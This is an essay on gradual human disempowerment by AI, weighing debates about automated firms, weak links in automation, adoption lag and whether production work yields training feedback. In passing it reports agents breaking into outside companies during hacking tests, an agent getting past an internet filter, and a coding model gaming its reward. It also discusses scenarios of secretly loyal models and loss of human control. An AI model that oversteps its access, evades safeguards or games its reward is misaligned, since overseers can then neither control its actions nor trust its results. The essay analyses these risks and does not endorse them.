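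Dependence makes it hard to reduce the share of work delegated to AI. When software takes over a job, the people who did it move on or retire, and firms stop training replacements. Firms may also redesign the work around the software, with more transactions and tighter timing than people could manage. After a few years, going back would mean doing a harder job with less experienced staff. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control.

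Automation can also concentrate control in the few people who own or run the automated firms, even if they began automating just to save on salaries. At a leading AI company, dozens of people may see a major release before it goes out, so an owner who wanted the model to be secretly loyal to him would have to get it past them. If AI did the research, the testing and the incident reports, he might not have to persuade anyone. An outsider could also seize the company more easily, since he could run it without the cooperation of its staff.

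The same owner could assign thousands of AI workers to audit the company and report problems. He might hire more people for oversight, at least for a while, because each could check more with AI's help. But he would have to choose to do this, and he would be paying for scrutiny of himself. Concentration gives power to particular people rather than to AI, so in the formula it affects who makes the decisions left to humans. It matters for the other drivers because having fewer people in charge leaves fewer who might object to handing the next decision to AI.

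### Would automated firms still serve their owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, objected in the comments under Critch's essay that competition explains why automated firms would produce a lot, but not why their shareholders would stop receiving the proceeds. He wrote that a firm run by aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people it works for want, would automate as fully as Critch's firms, join the same trading network and produce just as much. If food and clean air ran short, aligned systems would work to secure them and tell the board what was happening. Christiano concluded that the disaster requires badly misaligned AI, and that the natural remedy is to fix the AI.

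Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult it less. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each board would like the others to slow down, but slowing down alone would put its company at a competitive disadvantage. Critch added that nearly perfect alignment isn't the same as perfect alignment, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that small errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way, and much of the two men's disagreement is about that assumption.

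Christiano objected that a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. Another commenter pointed out that the leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, so if their leaders had truthful AI advisers, they would hear about the danger and could force a halt. Critch still guessed that there was at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

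The objection is strong against Critch's ending but much weaker against the claim that AI's influence will grow. Christiano's aligned firms are also fully automated, so AI would still direct nearly all production, but the shareholders would be pleased with the results. AI could run the economy even if it were aligned and its owners cared about everyone else, so anyone who worries about its influence because people might suffer has to show that one of those conditions doesn't hold.

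Davidson makes a similar case against *Gradual Disempowerment*. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems were paid, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He doesn't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control, since they could ask truthful AI for advice and are few enough to strike a deal. So he expects extreme concentration of power. He guesses that all humans losing power even though technical alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

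Kulveit replied that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, so people who live on investments alone would be more exposed to political change than people who can also work. Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The history supports Kulveit's point that ownership doesn't guarantee control, but it also suggests that people who are losing control tend to notice and fight.

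Davidson also doubts that the scenario's level of misalignment would last. The misalignment has to be bad enough to cause harm for years but not so bad that AI sabotages attempts to fix it. He would expect millions of AI workers studying the problem either to solve it or to be deceiving people on purpose, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. He concedes that people might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI that would make them better than people do.

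### Taking decisions back

A gradual process leaves time to respond, and Davidson suggests using AI to help deal with problems as they appear. A company that regrets giving its software so much authority can withdraw that authority if it notices the problem, has controls that work, and can find someone or something else to do the job. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to stop some of what their AI was doing.

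From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning used to train its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

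Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests. The company then halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, and reports that OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved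 GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The August pauses seem to have done the companies little harm. A two-week pause is about 15% of a three-month training run. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released a new model the day after it described its own pause. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cites unnamed sources for a revenue figure well above the roughly $40 billion reported in mid-August. If the pauses drove customers away, it doesn't show in those numbers. The September pause and the cancelled release could do much more harm.

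These episodes count against any claim that competition makes stopping impossible, since both companies stopped work while their rivals carried on. But competition still created pressure to continue. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. That is close to the bargain between boards that Critch thought was missing. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

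The pauses are weaker evidence that people can take back authority over infrastructure, because the companies mainly paused training. Stopping a training run delays the next model, but customers can still run more copies of the current one and let it make more decisions. Such a pause slows capability but doesn't slow the other two factors, so it could widen the gap between influence and capability. OpenAI's September announcement also covered tool use, which comes closer to withdrawing work from AI, though most press reports described the announcement as a pause in training.

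A training run is also unusually easy to interrupt, because the developer saves the model's state at intervals and can resume from the last save. Expensive chips sit idle during the pause, but nobody outside the company relies on the unfinished model. In a chip factory, by contrast, wafers spend weeks or months in processing, and a sudden stop can ruin them. On a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second, so if the operator switches off the controller, people or another system must take over at once.

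Suppose a utility once employed 200 control-room operators and kept only 30 after AI took over. Training an operator takes two years, and each experienced operator can train two others at a time. If the utility decided to remove the AI, it would have 90 operators after two years and wouldn't get back to 200 until the end of the fourth. Until then, even with a working off switch, it would have to keep using the AI or cut people's power.

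This is why shutting an AI system down and recovering from its influence are separate problems. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a project summary, makes the same distinction in its title. In a comment on it, David Manheim objects that people can only lose control they have now, and that writers on disempowerment leave that control poorly defined. For the grid, at least, an operator can define it fairly well by asking how many hours its staff could run the system without AI and how much of the demand they could meet.

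It could keep that number up by having staff run the grid by hand for a few days each year. The drills would cost money and bring no immediate return, so a company in a competitive market would be tempted to skip them. A grid operator with no rivals has less excuse to skip them, and its regulator could make them a condition of its licence.

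## The case that slow steps hold the loop back

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of work that AI can do and 10 days of review that only people can do. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the review would still take 10 days, so the project could be at most 10 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The review is a weak link, a step that no other step can replace, so its speed limits the speed of the whole project.

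Finishing more projects is harder than finishing one project sooner. If the reviewers were already busy all day, projects would pile up waiting for review, and the company would complete no more of them in a year than before. To complete ten times as many, it would have to reassign everyone who used to do the other 90% of the work to reviewing.

Forethought's odds of acceleration are conditional on full automation, so they don't apply if AI does only 90% of the work, or even 99%. Sceptics think automation could stay at that level for a long time.

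### How far one input can replace another

Most real work is less rigid than the 100-day project. A company might stop reviewing trivial changes, or run thousands of automated tests so that reviewers have less to check. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is zero, the firm always uses the two in the same proportion, as a carmaker uses four wheels for every body.

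When σ is below one, a firm buys more of an input as it gets cheaper, but not enough to offset the lower price, so the input's share of the budget shrinks. Each further improvement then applies to a smaller part of the budget, which puts a ceiling on the total gain. When σ is one or more, the share doesn't shrink, so the gain has no ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), two Stanford economists, give a formula for the ceiling in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft paper. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

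(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies their model to a case in which AI takes over tasks that account for 90% of costs, while the other 10% stays the same. The figures are multiples of the original output.

| σ | AI's tasks become 100 times as productive | AI's tasks become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 63 | No limit |

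At 0.5, the results happen to match the 100-day project. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, output less than triples, and improving the AI further adds almost nothing. At 0.75, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. So two people who agree on how much of the work AI will take over could still disagree enormously about the result.

The case for a low value of σ rests partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of these studies that favours 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ between tasks, because the figures also capture firms switching whole tasks from people to machines.

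Their other evidence is the history of computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A σ below one predicts a falling share for something that keeps getting cheaper. But the data were published in 2024, before the data-centre spending of 2025 and 2026, and they cover computers that needed people to do most of the work around them.

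### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a large set of essential tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A machine can replace a person completely within a task, but more output from one task can't easily make up for too little from another.

To measure past automation, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. They combined its answers with official statistics on US private business from 1950 to 2023 and on five industries, including computers and farming. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 81% in 2023.

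The model implies that switching a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve at their tasks faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving just as fast at the tasks they already did. Better machines therefore added little to growth unless firms also used them for more tasks.

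These estimates depend heavily on the AI tool's judgements. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation it reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In the same model, automating whole categories of work gives surprisingly small gains. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If machines produced all of it with infinite productivity, national output would rise by about 2% with a σ of 0.5, and by less with a σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. With a σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by about 18%.

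The 18% figure leaves out what the displaced workers would do next. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain in the model would be about 48%. That would be an enormous change for the people involved, but it would be a one-off gain rather than an explosion.

The projections add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research makes more automation possible. In the version based on private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth. In the version where machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

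The model has its own counterpart to the returns parameter r, and growth explodes if it is above one. In the computer-industry version it is 2.06, yet the explosion still takes decades because the last weak links disappear slowly. This strongly supports the sceptics, since a loop can be far above the threshold for acceleration and still be slow. The private-business version is less reassuring than its growth figures suggest. Its parameter is 0.95, so small changes in the inputs could push it above one, and growth would eventually reach 19% a year even without an explosion.

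None of this measures the weak links in the AI production stack. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the model can't represent an AI company that automates its research long before anyone automates the rest. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, helping a dementia patient through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers could hold back national output but wouldn't stop an AI system from designing a chip, though a shortage of electricians could well delay a data centre. The stack's own weak links may include computing power for experiments and the unwritten skills of chip engineers, and they may be easier or harder to remove than the economy's.

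### Why adoption lags behind invention

Weak links limit what people get out of the AI they use. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people are also slow to start using it. According to a blog summary of the essay by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four steps. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each step has its own speed limit. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared AI to electricity in factories, which required changes to organisations and business models as well as new equipment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the more recent example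 of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. A more capable AI model wouldn't remove the obstacles to modernising it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, influence should grow more slowly than capability, the opposite of what Critch's stories suggest. A model directs decisions only when an organisation lets it, and many organisations have reasons to hold back. A doctor who left a diagnosis to a chatbot could face a malpractice claim or lose her licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI often speeds up parts of a job where earlier technology has already made most of the available gains, while regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest.

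One of their examples shows that adoption can be slow and then suddenly speed up. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing automatically between kinds of model, and use rose dramatically. A single company removed the obstacle with one product update, which also moved a small decision from users to the software.

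Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would escape these limits, because better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", since they want people to maintain some of the limits on purpose. That makes it weaker as a forecast, because people may not maintain them. A hospital may be legally required to keep a doctor's signature, but a chip factory may drop an engineer's approval once a manager decides it costs too much.

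A long lag also creates a backlog of unused capability. If organisations take ten years to make full use of a new model, AI's influence could keep growing for a decade after the models stopped improving. So influence could later grow faster than capability, even if adoption is slow today.

### What faster coding has produced

If weak links matter, they should already be visible in software, where automation has gone furthest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks for them in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

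The gains shrank at nearly every step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as reviewing and coordinating. The σ that fits their data is 0.25, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's. In the earlier example, where AI does 90% of the work, that value would limit the total gain to a factor of about 2.2. The model also implies that a modest improvement near the end of the process can raise final output more than a large one at the start, because the later improvement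 passes through fewer human steps.

Some of the drop may have other causes. AI tools can write far more lines than a job needs, so 17 times the code probably wasn't 17 times the useful work. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases wouldn't show.

Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. People may not have had time to discover the apps, or the apps may have been poor. This finding matters less for the software loop, because an AI company that writes a better training program for itself doesn't need anyone to download it. The study doesn't cover such internal software.

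*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen at the slow step. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The study analysed the records of 802 developers at the firm and based its estimates on the 564 who had been active for at least three months.

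The firm reached its target, but only after ten months. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their early 2025 level. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change among other developers at the firm over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

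The engineers could use AI without limit, so He and colleagues consider the results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The extra output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

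Human review then fell behind. The firm's pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

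Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain over the years.

The firm dealt with its weak link partly by letting AI review code and partly by accepting less human review. This supports the view that the loop will speed up, but it also closely resembles what the managers of the imaginary chip factory did when they dropped the engineer's approval. The study doesn't show that influence outgrew capability, because the models improved over the same period and it can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use.

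### When slow steps speed up

The firm's response illustrates the main reply to the weak-link argument, which is that companies put money and attention into their slow steps. At the start of the 100-day project, halving the review time would have saved 5% of the total. Once AI has sped up the other steps, the project takes 10.9 days, 10 of them for review, and halving the review time would save 46%. A company that had ignored the review would now have a strong reason to speed it up, which adds to the competitive pressure to drop human approval.

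Money can't shorten every slow step so easily, though. A firm can buy AI reviews within weeks, but a training run still takes months and a new chip factory takes years. Companies also tend to automate the easy tasks first, so the remaining ones may be the hardest. Jones and Tonetti's model includes this difficulty, which is one reason the growth it predicts accelerates so slowly.

Defenders of the loop also point out that AI companies don't have to wait for others to adopt AI. Their engineers build the tools, know how to use them and can start the day a model is ready. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's staff were copying snippets of code out of chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and by 2025–2026 had agents that could write entire files. The software loop would need only a few companies to adopt AI this quickly. The chip and power loops need manufacturers,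 utilities and construction firms to adopt it too, and the money for more chips has to come from customers or investors. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against those loops than against the automation of software research.

Slow steps can limit how fast growth happens without limiting how far it eventually goes. If AI takes over half of the slow tenth, the project's maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 20, and when only 1% of the work remains slow, it rises to 100. Even the original ninefold gain would cut a year of research to less than six weeks. With a σ of 0.3, the same automation would still cut it to about four and a half months.

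The ceiling would be permanent only if there were a task that AI could never take over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always had to do 3% of the tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. But in the model's private-business version, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same with or without that 3%, so economists couldn't tell from the statistics in time whether the limit was real.

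## Does running a production stage yield useful training data?

A company that speeds up a slow production step gets its chips, electricity or software sooner. But the work itself improves the company's AI only if it produces training feedback, and many jobs produce very little.

Turning work into training feedback takes four steps. In the cooling plant of the imaginary chip factory, the model slows a pump, and sensors record the temperature and electricity use over the next hour. A formula turns those readings into a score, and the developer changes the model so that it chooses high-scoring settings more often. Any of these steps can go wrong. The sensors might miss wear on a bearing, or the formula might reward saving electricity so heavily that the model lets the factory overheat.

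The last step can take two forms. The developer can adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, in which case the lesson may also help with other jobs. Or the system can save something outside the model, such as a better program or notes for the next attempt. The factory then has a better way to run its pumps, but the model is no more capable than before.

### What makes feedback useful

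Feedback helps most when outcomes arrive quickly and are easy to check, and when the developer can tell which action caused them. Outcomes also have to vary, so a model learns little from a power station that runs smoothly.

Speed and cost matter because outcomes are noisy, so detecting a small improvement takes many trials. By a standard rule of thumb, a developer needs about 14,000 trials of each version to tell whether a new model succeeds 91% of the time when the old one succeeded 90% of the time. A coding product with a million requests a day supplies all 28,000 trials in 40 minutes. A single robot that takes a minute per trial needs 19 days. If each trial meant building a chip factory, the comparison would take longer than a human lifetime.

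The table compares the stages of the AI production stack on these conditions. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Stage | Time to an outcome | Cost of checking | Tracing the outcome to an action | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research code | Minutes to days | Low where tests exist | Easy, by running it with and without the change | High |
| Training runs | Hours for a small run, months for a full one | Very high at full size | Hard, because one run combines many changes | Moderate |
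| Data centres | Seconds to days | Low | Fairly easy, by trying a change on some machines first | High for workloads, low for serious failures |
| Chip design | Hours in simulation, many months in silicon | Low in simulation, very high in silicon | Fairly easy in simulation | High |
| Chip factories | Seconds for sensor readings, weeks or months for a finished wafer | High | Hard, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps | Low while the process is stable |
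| Power | Seconds | Low in normal running | Moderate | Low, because blackouts are rare |
| Robots | Seconds to minutes | Depends on the task | Fairly easy for short tasks | High if something can reset the scene |
| Raw materials | Hours to years | High | Hard, because the ore varies too | High |

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a script that scores new versions. The models propose changes, the script runs and scores the changed programs, and the system stores the results in a database. It then shows the models some of the best programs so far and prompts them for a better one.

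Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A poor choice can leave a machine with free processors but no free memory, so that nothing else fits on it. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The winning rule is a few lines of arithmetic that engineers can read, and it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini depends on, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

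A 1% saving on a three-month training run is about a day. Google would need about 41 such pairs of gains to double its effective compute, if both gains applied in full to training. The gains are small, and they came from resources rather than training feedback. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) notes that this kind of search improves solutions without updating the model. Finding the new rule did not make Gemini better at programming. AlphaEvolve's developers suggested training later models on what the search found, which would be training feedback in the full sense.

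A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool in designing TPUs, Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used it to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of workable plans from 14% to over 88%. It has now contributed to several stages of the stack, but mostly through calculations and simulations, and it didn't need to experiment on a live grid.

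These accounts come from Google, which now sells the product. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists many satisfied customers, including the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of a large model after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Because the list covers only successes, we can't use it to estimate how often the method fails.

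People also still have to write the scoring script, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid answers. AlphaEvolve sped up the search, but the weak link was the slow human work of deciding what to search for.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds a training step that AlphaEvolve lacks. While a small language model searches for better programs for a circle-packing problem, the system uses the scores to update the model's weights. The model improved its programs faster than one without this training and ended with better results. It also did better on average on other problems, though its best solutions there were only slightly better. This is direct evidence that feedback from one task can improve a model at others. But the tasks were similar, since they all involved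 writing a program to raise a score.

### Coding models that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes give only about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but different from learning to write better code.

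The company has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. In a comparison with the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3%.

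They prefer real users because a simulated user is much harder to build than a simulated computer. A model can also sometimes tell that its environment is fake and behave differently, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Composer's weights did change, so its gains could carry over to other work, but Cursor's published comparison covers only its own product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 outscored the lower effort settings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a set of coding tests. Its fast mode averaged $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting. It's hard to say how much of this performance came from users, since Cursor started with an open-source model and also trained it in simulated environments.

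Even a gain limited to coding matters for the loop, because so much AI research is coding. But the signal depends on users paying attention. If programmers accept edits without reading them, as the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study suggest they might, the developer learns very little from their acceptance. So handing more decisions to AI can make the feedback from those decisions less useful.

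### Robots that run their own experiments

Software agents can rerun a failed test in seconds, but when a robot drops a pin, somebody has to pick it up before the next attempt. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents automate this resetting along with the rest of the research, using eight stations that each had a two-armed robot and its own agent.

People help with the first phase. For each task, they record a few minutes of successes and failures, and an agent writes code that tells the two apart. For example, the code that checks whether a zip tie is fastened uses images of the strap from two cameras and returns a result in under 150 milliseconds. The agents also write code that puts the objects back for another try. People assess this code and have it improved until it works, and after that it isn't changed.

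In the second phase, the agents work alone. They read research papers, choose a training method, run the robot, study the recordings and change the code. They also copy promising ideas from each other. With this method, robots learned to push a T-shaped block into position, put pins into 4 mm holes and cut a zip tie, with a success rate of 99%.

That figure allows up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only about 40% of them would reach 99%. They aren't independent, because the robot sees what went wrong and can adjust. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill, but for a factory that needs the pin in the hole on the first try, the relevant figure is the first-attempt success rate.

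All three coding agents tested solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed with real robots, where friction and movement vary from one trial to the next.

Adding robots sped up the work, with diminishing returns. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. In the growth formula, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used for software. Two short tasks are too few to determine λ for robotics, but the agents did spend more of their time reading each other's work as the group grew, which is the kind of coordination overhead Ord had in mind.

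After the pin task, the agents wrote up what had worked, and their notes helped other agents reach a high success rate at fitting graphics chips, the kind that run AI, into a motherboard. The notes and the robots' control programs improved, but the language models that wrote them stayed the same. Clark points out in *Import AI 463* that harder tasks would probably need people to score and reset them, so the method can go only as far as those two jobs can be automated. Checking a weld inside a wall or resetting a half-built chip factory is harder than checking a pin.

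### The dispute over chip placement

In 2021, Google researchers claimed in *Nature* that their AI could lay out a chip's large blocks, such as its memory, at least as well as human experts and in under six hours. The system, now called AlphaChip, places the blocks one at a time, then learns from a score for the layout's wire length, density and congestion. If the claim holds, this is a clear case of AI getting better at a production stage by running it.

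Markov (2023) argued in *The False Dawn* that the claim doesn't hold. He cited two evaluations in which the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics hadn't run the method properly. AlphaChip is supposed to train on other chips first, and one of the evaluations had skipped that step. They compared this to judging the Go-playing program AlphaGo before it had trained on any games. They also say Google has used AlphaChip in designing advanced chips across its parent company, Alphabet.

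Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since revised their work to answer the reply, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They started from the practised version that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added tests with more recent chip technology. Human experts and an improved form of simulated annealing still did better, with far less computing power. Cheng and colleagues also tried the practice step themselves and concluded that Google's claims about it need further confirmation. As of November 2025, the data and code behind the original paper were still not fully available.

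So the public evidence favours the critics, and Google's best evidence is private. Two of AlphaChip's creators now run the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence, and Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits them with using AI to design four generations of TPUs. That doesn't show that their AI beats the alternatives. In *Communications of the ACM*, the chip-design researcher Patrick Madden asks why Google doesn't run AlphaChip on the public benchmarks, where he says success would astonish everyone.

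AlphaChip is a specialised system, so even if Google is right, practice on chips would make it better at placing blocks on chips, but not at writing software or running a power station.

### When feedback makes AI worse

Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose information with each generation. Suppose one in every hundred maintenance reports describes a rare pump fault, and a model trained on those reports writes a hundred new ones with the fault at the same rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the new reports mentions the fault. A successor trained only on those reports would have no examples of it to learn from or pass on. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare cases tend to disappear first, and they may be the most important ones in a power grid or a chip factory.

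The usual remedy is to keep including real data. If half of each new set of a hundred reports came from actual pumps, a lost fault would have about a 40% chance of returning in each round. Keeping the original reports would prevent the loss, though the fault's share of the data would shrink as artificial reports accumulated.

An outside check, such as a test that runs every AI-written program and discards the broken ones, can stop errors from building up, but it can't bring back the kinds of program that the model no longer writes. Developers therefore need both outside checks and fresh data. Cursor gets fresh data by starting each round with new work from real users, and AlphaEvolve checks its output by running every program it proposes.

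Checks fail when the score differs from what people want, and Composer exploited two such gaps. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed a fall in editing. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in a real product, because users who need something done will complain. The argument is good when applied to coding tools, where users notice problems quickly, but much weaker when applied to a chip that fails after three years.

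A score can also mislead without any cheating. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible performance. But the scores were noisy, and the winning designs improved less on the final tests than they had during the search. Choosing the highest of thousands of noisy scores partly selects for luck. Testing on fresh data reveals the problem, which is why Google checked its data-centre rule on newer workloads before using it.

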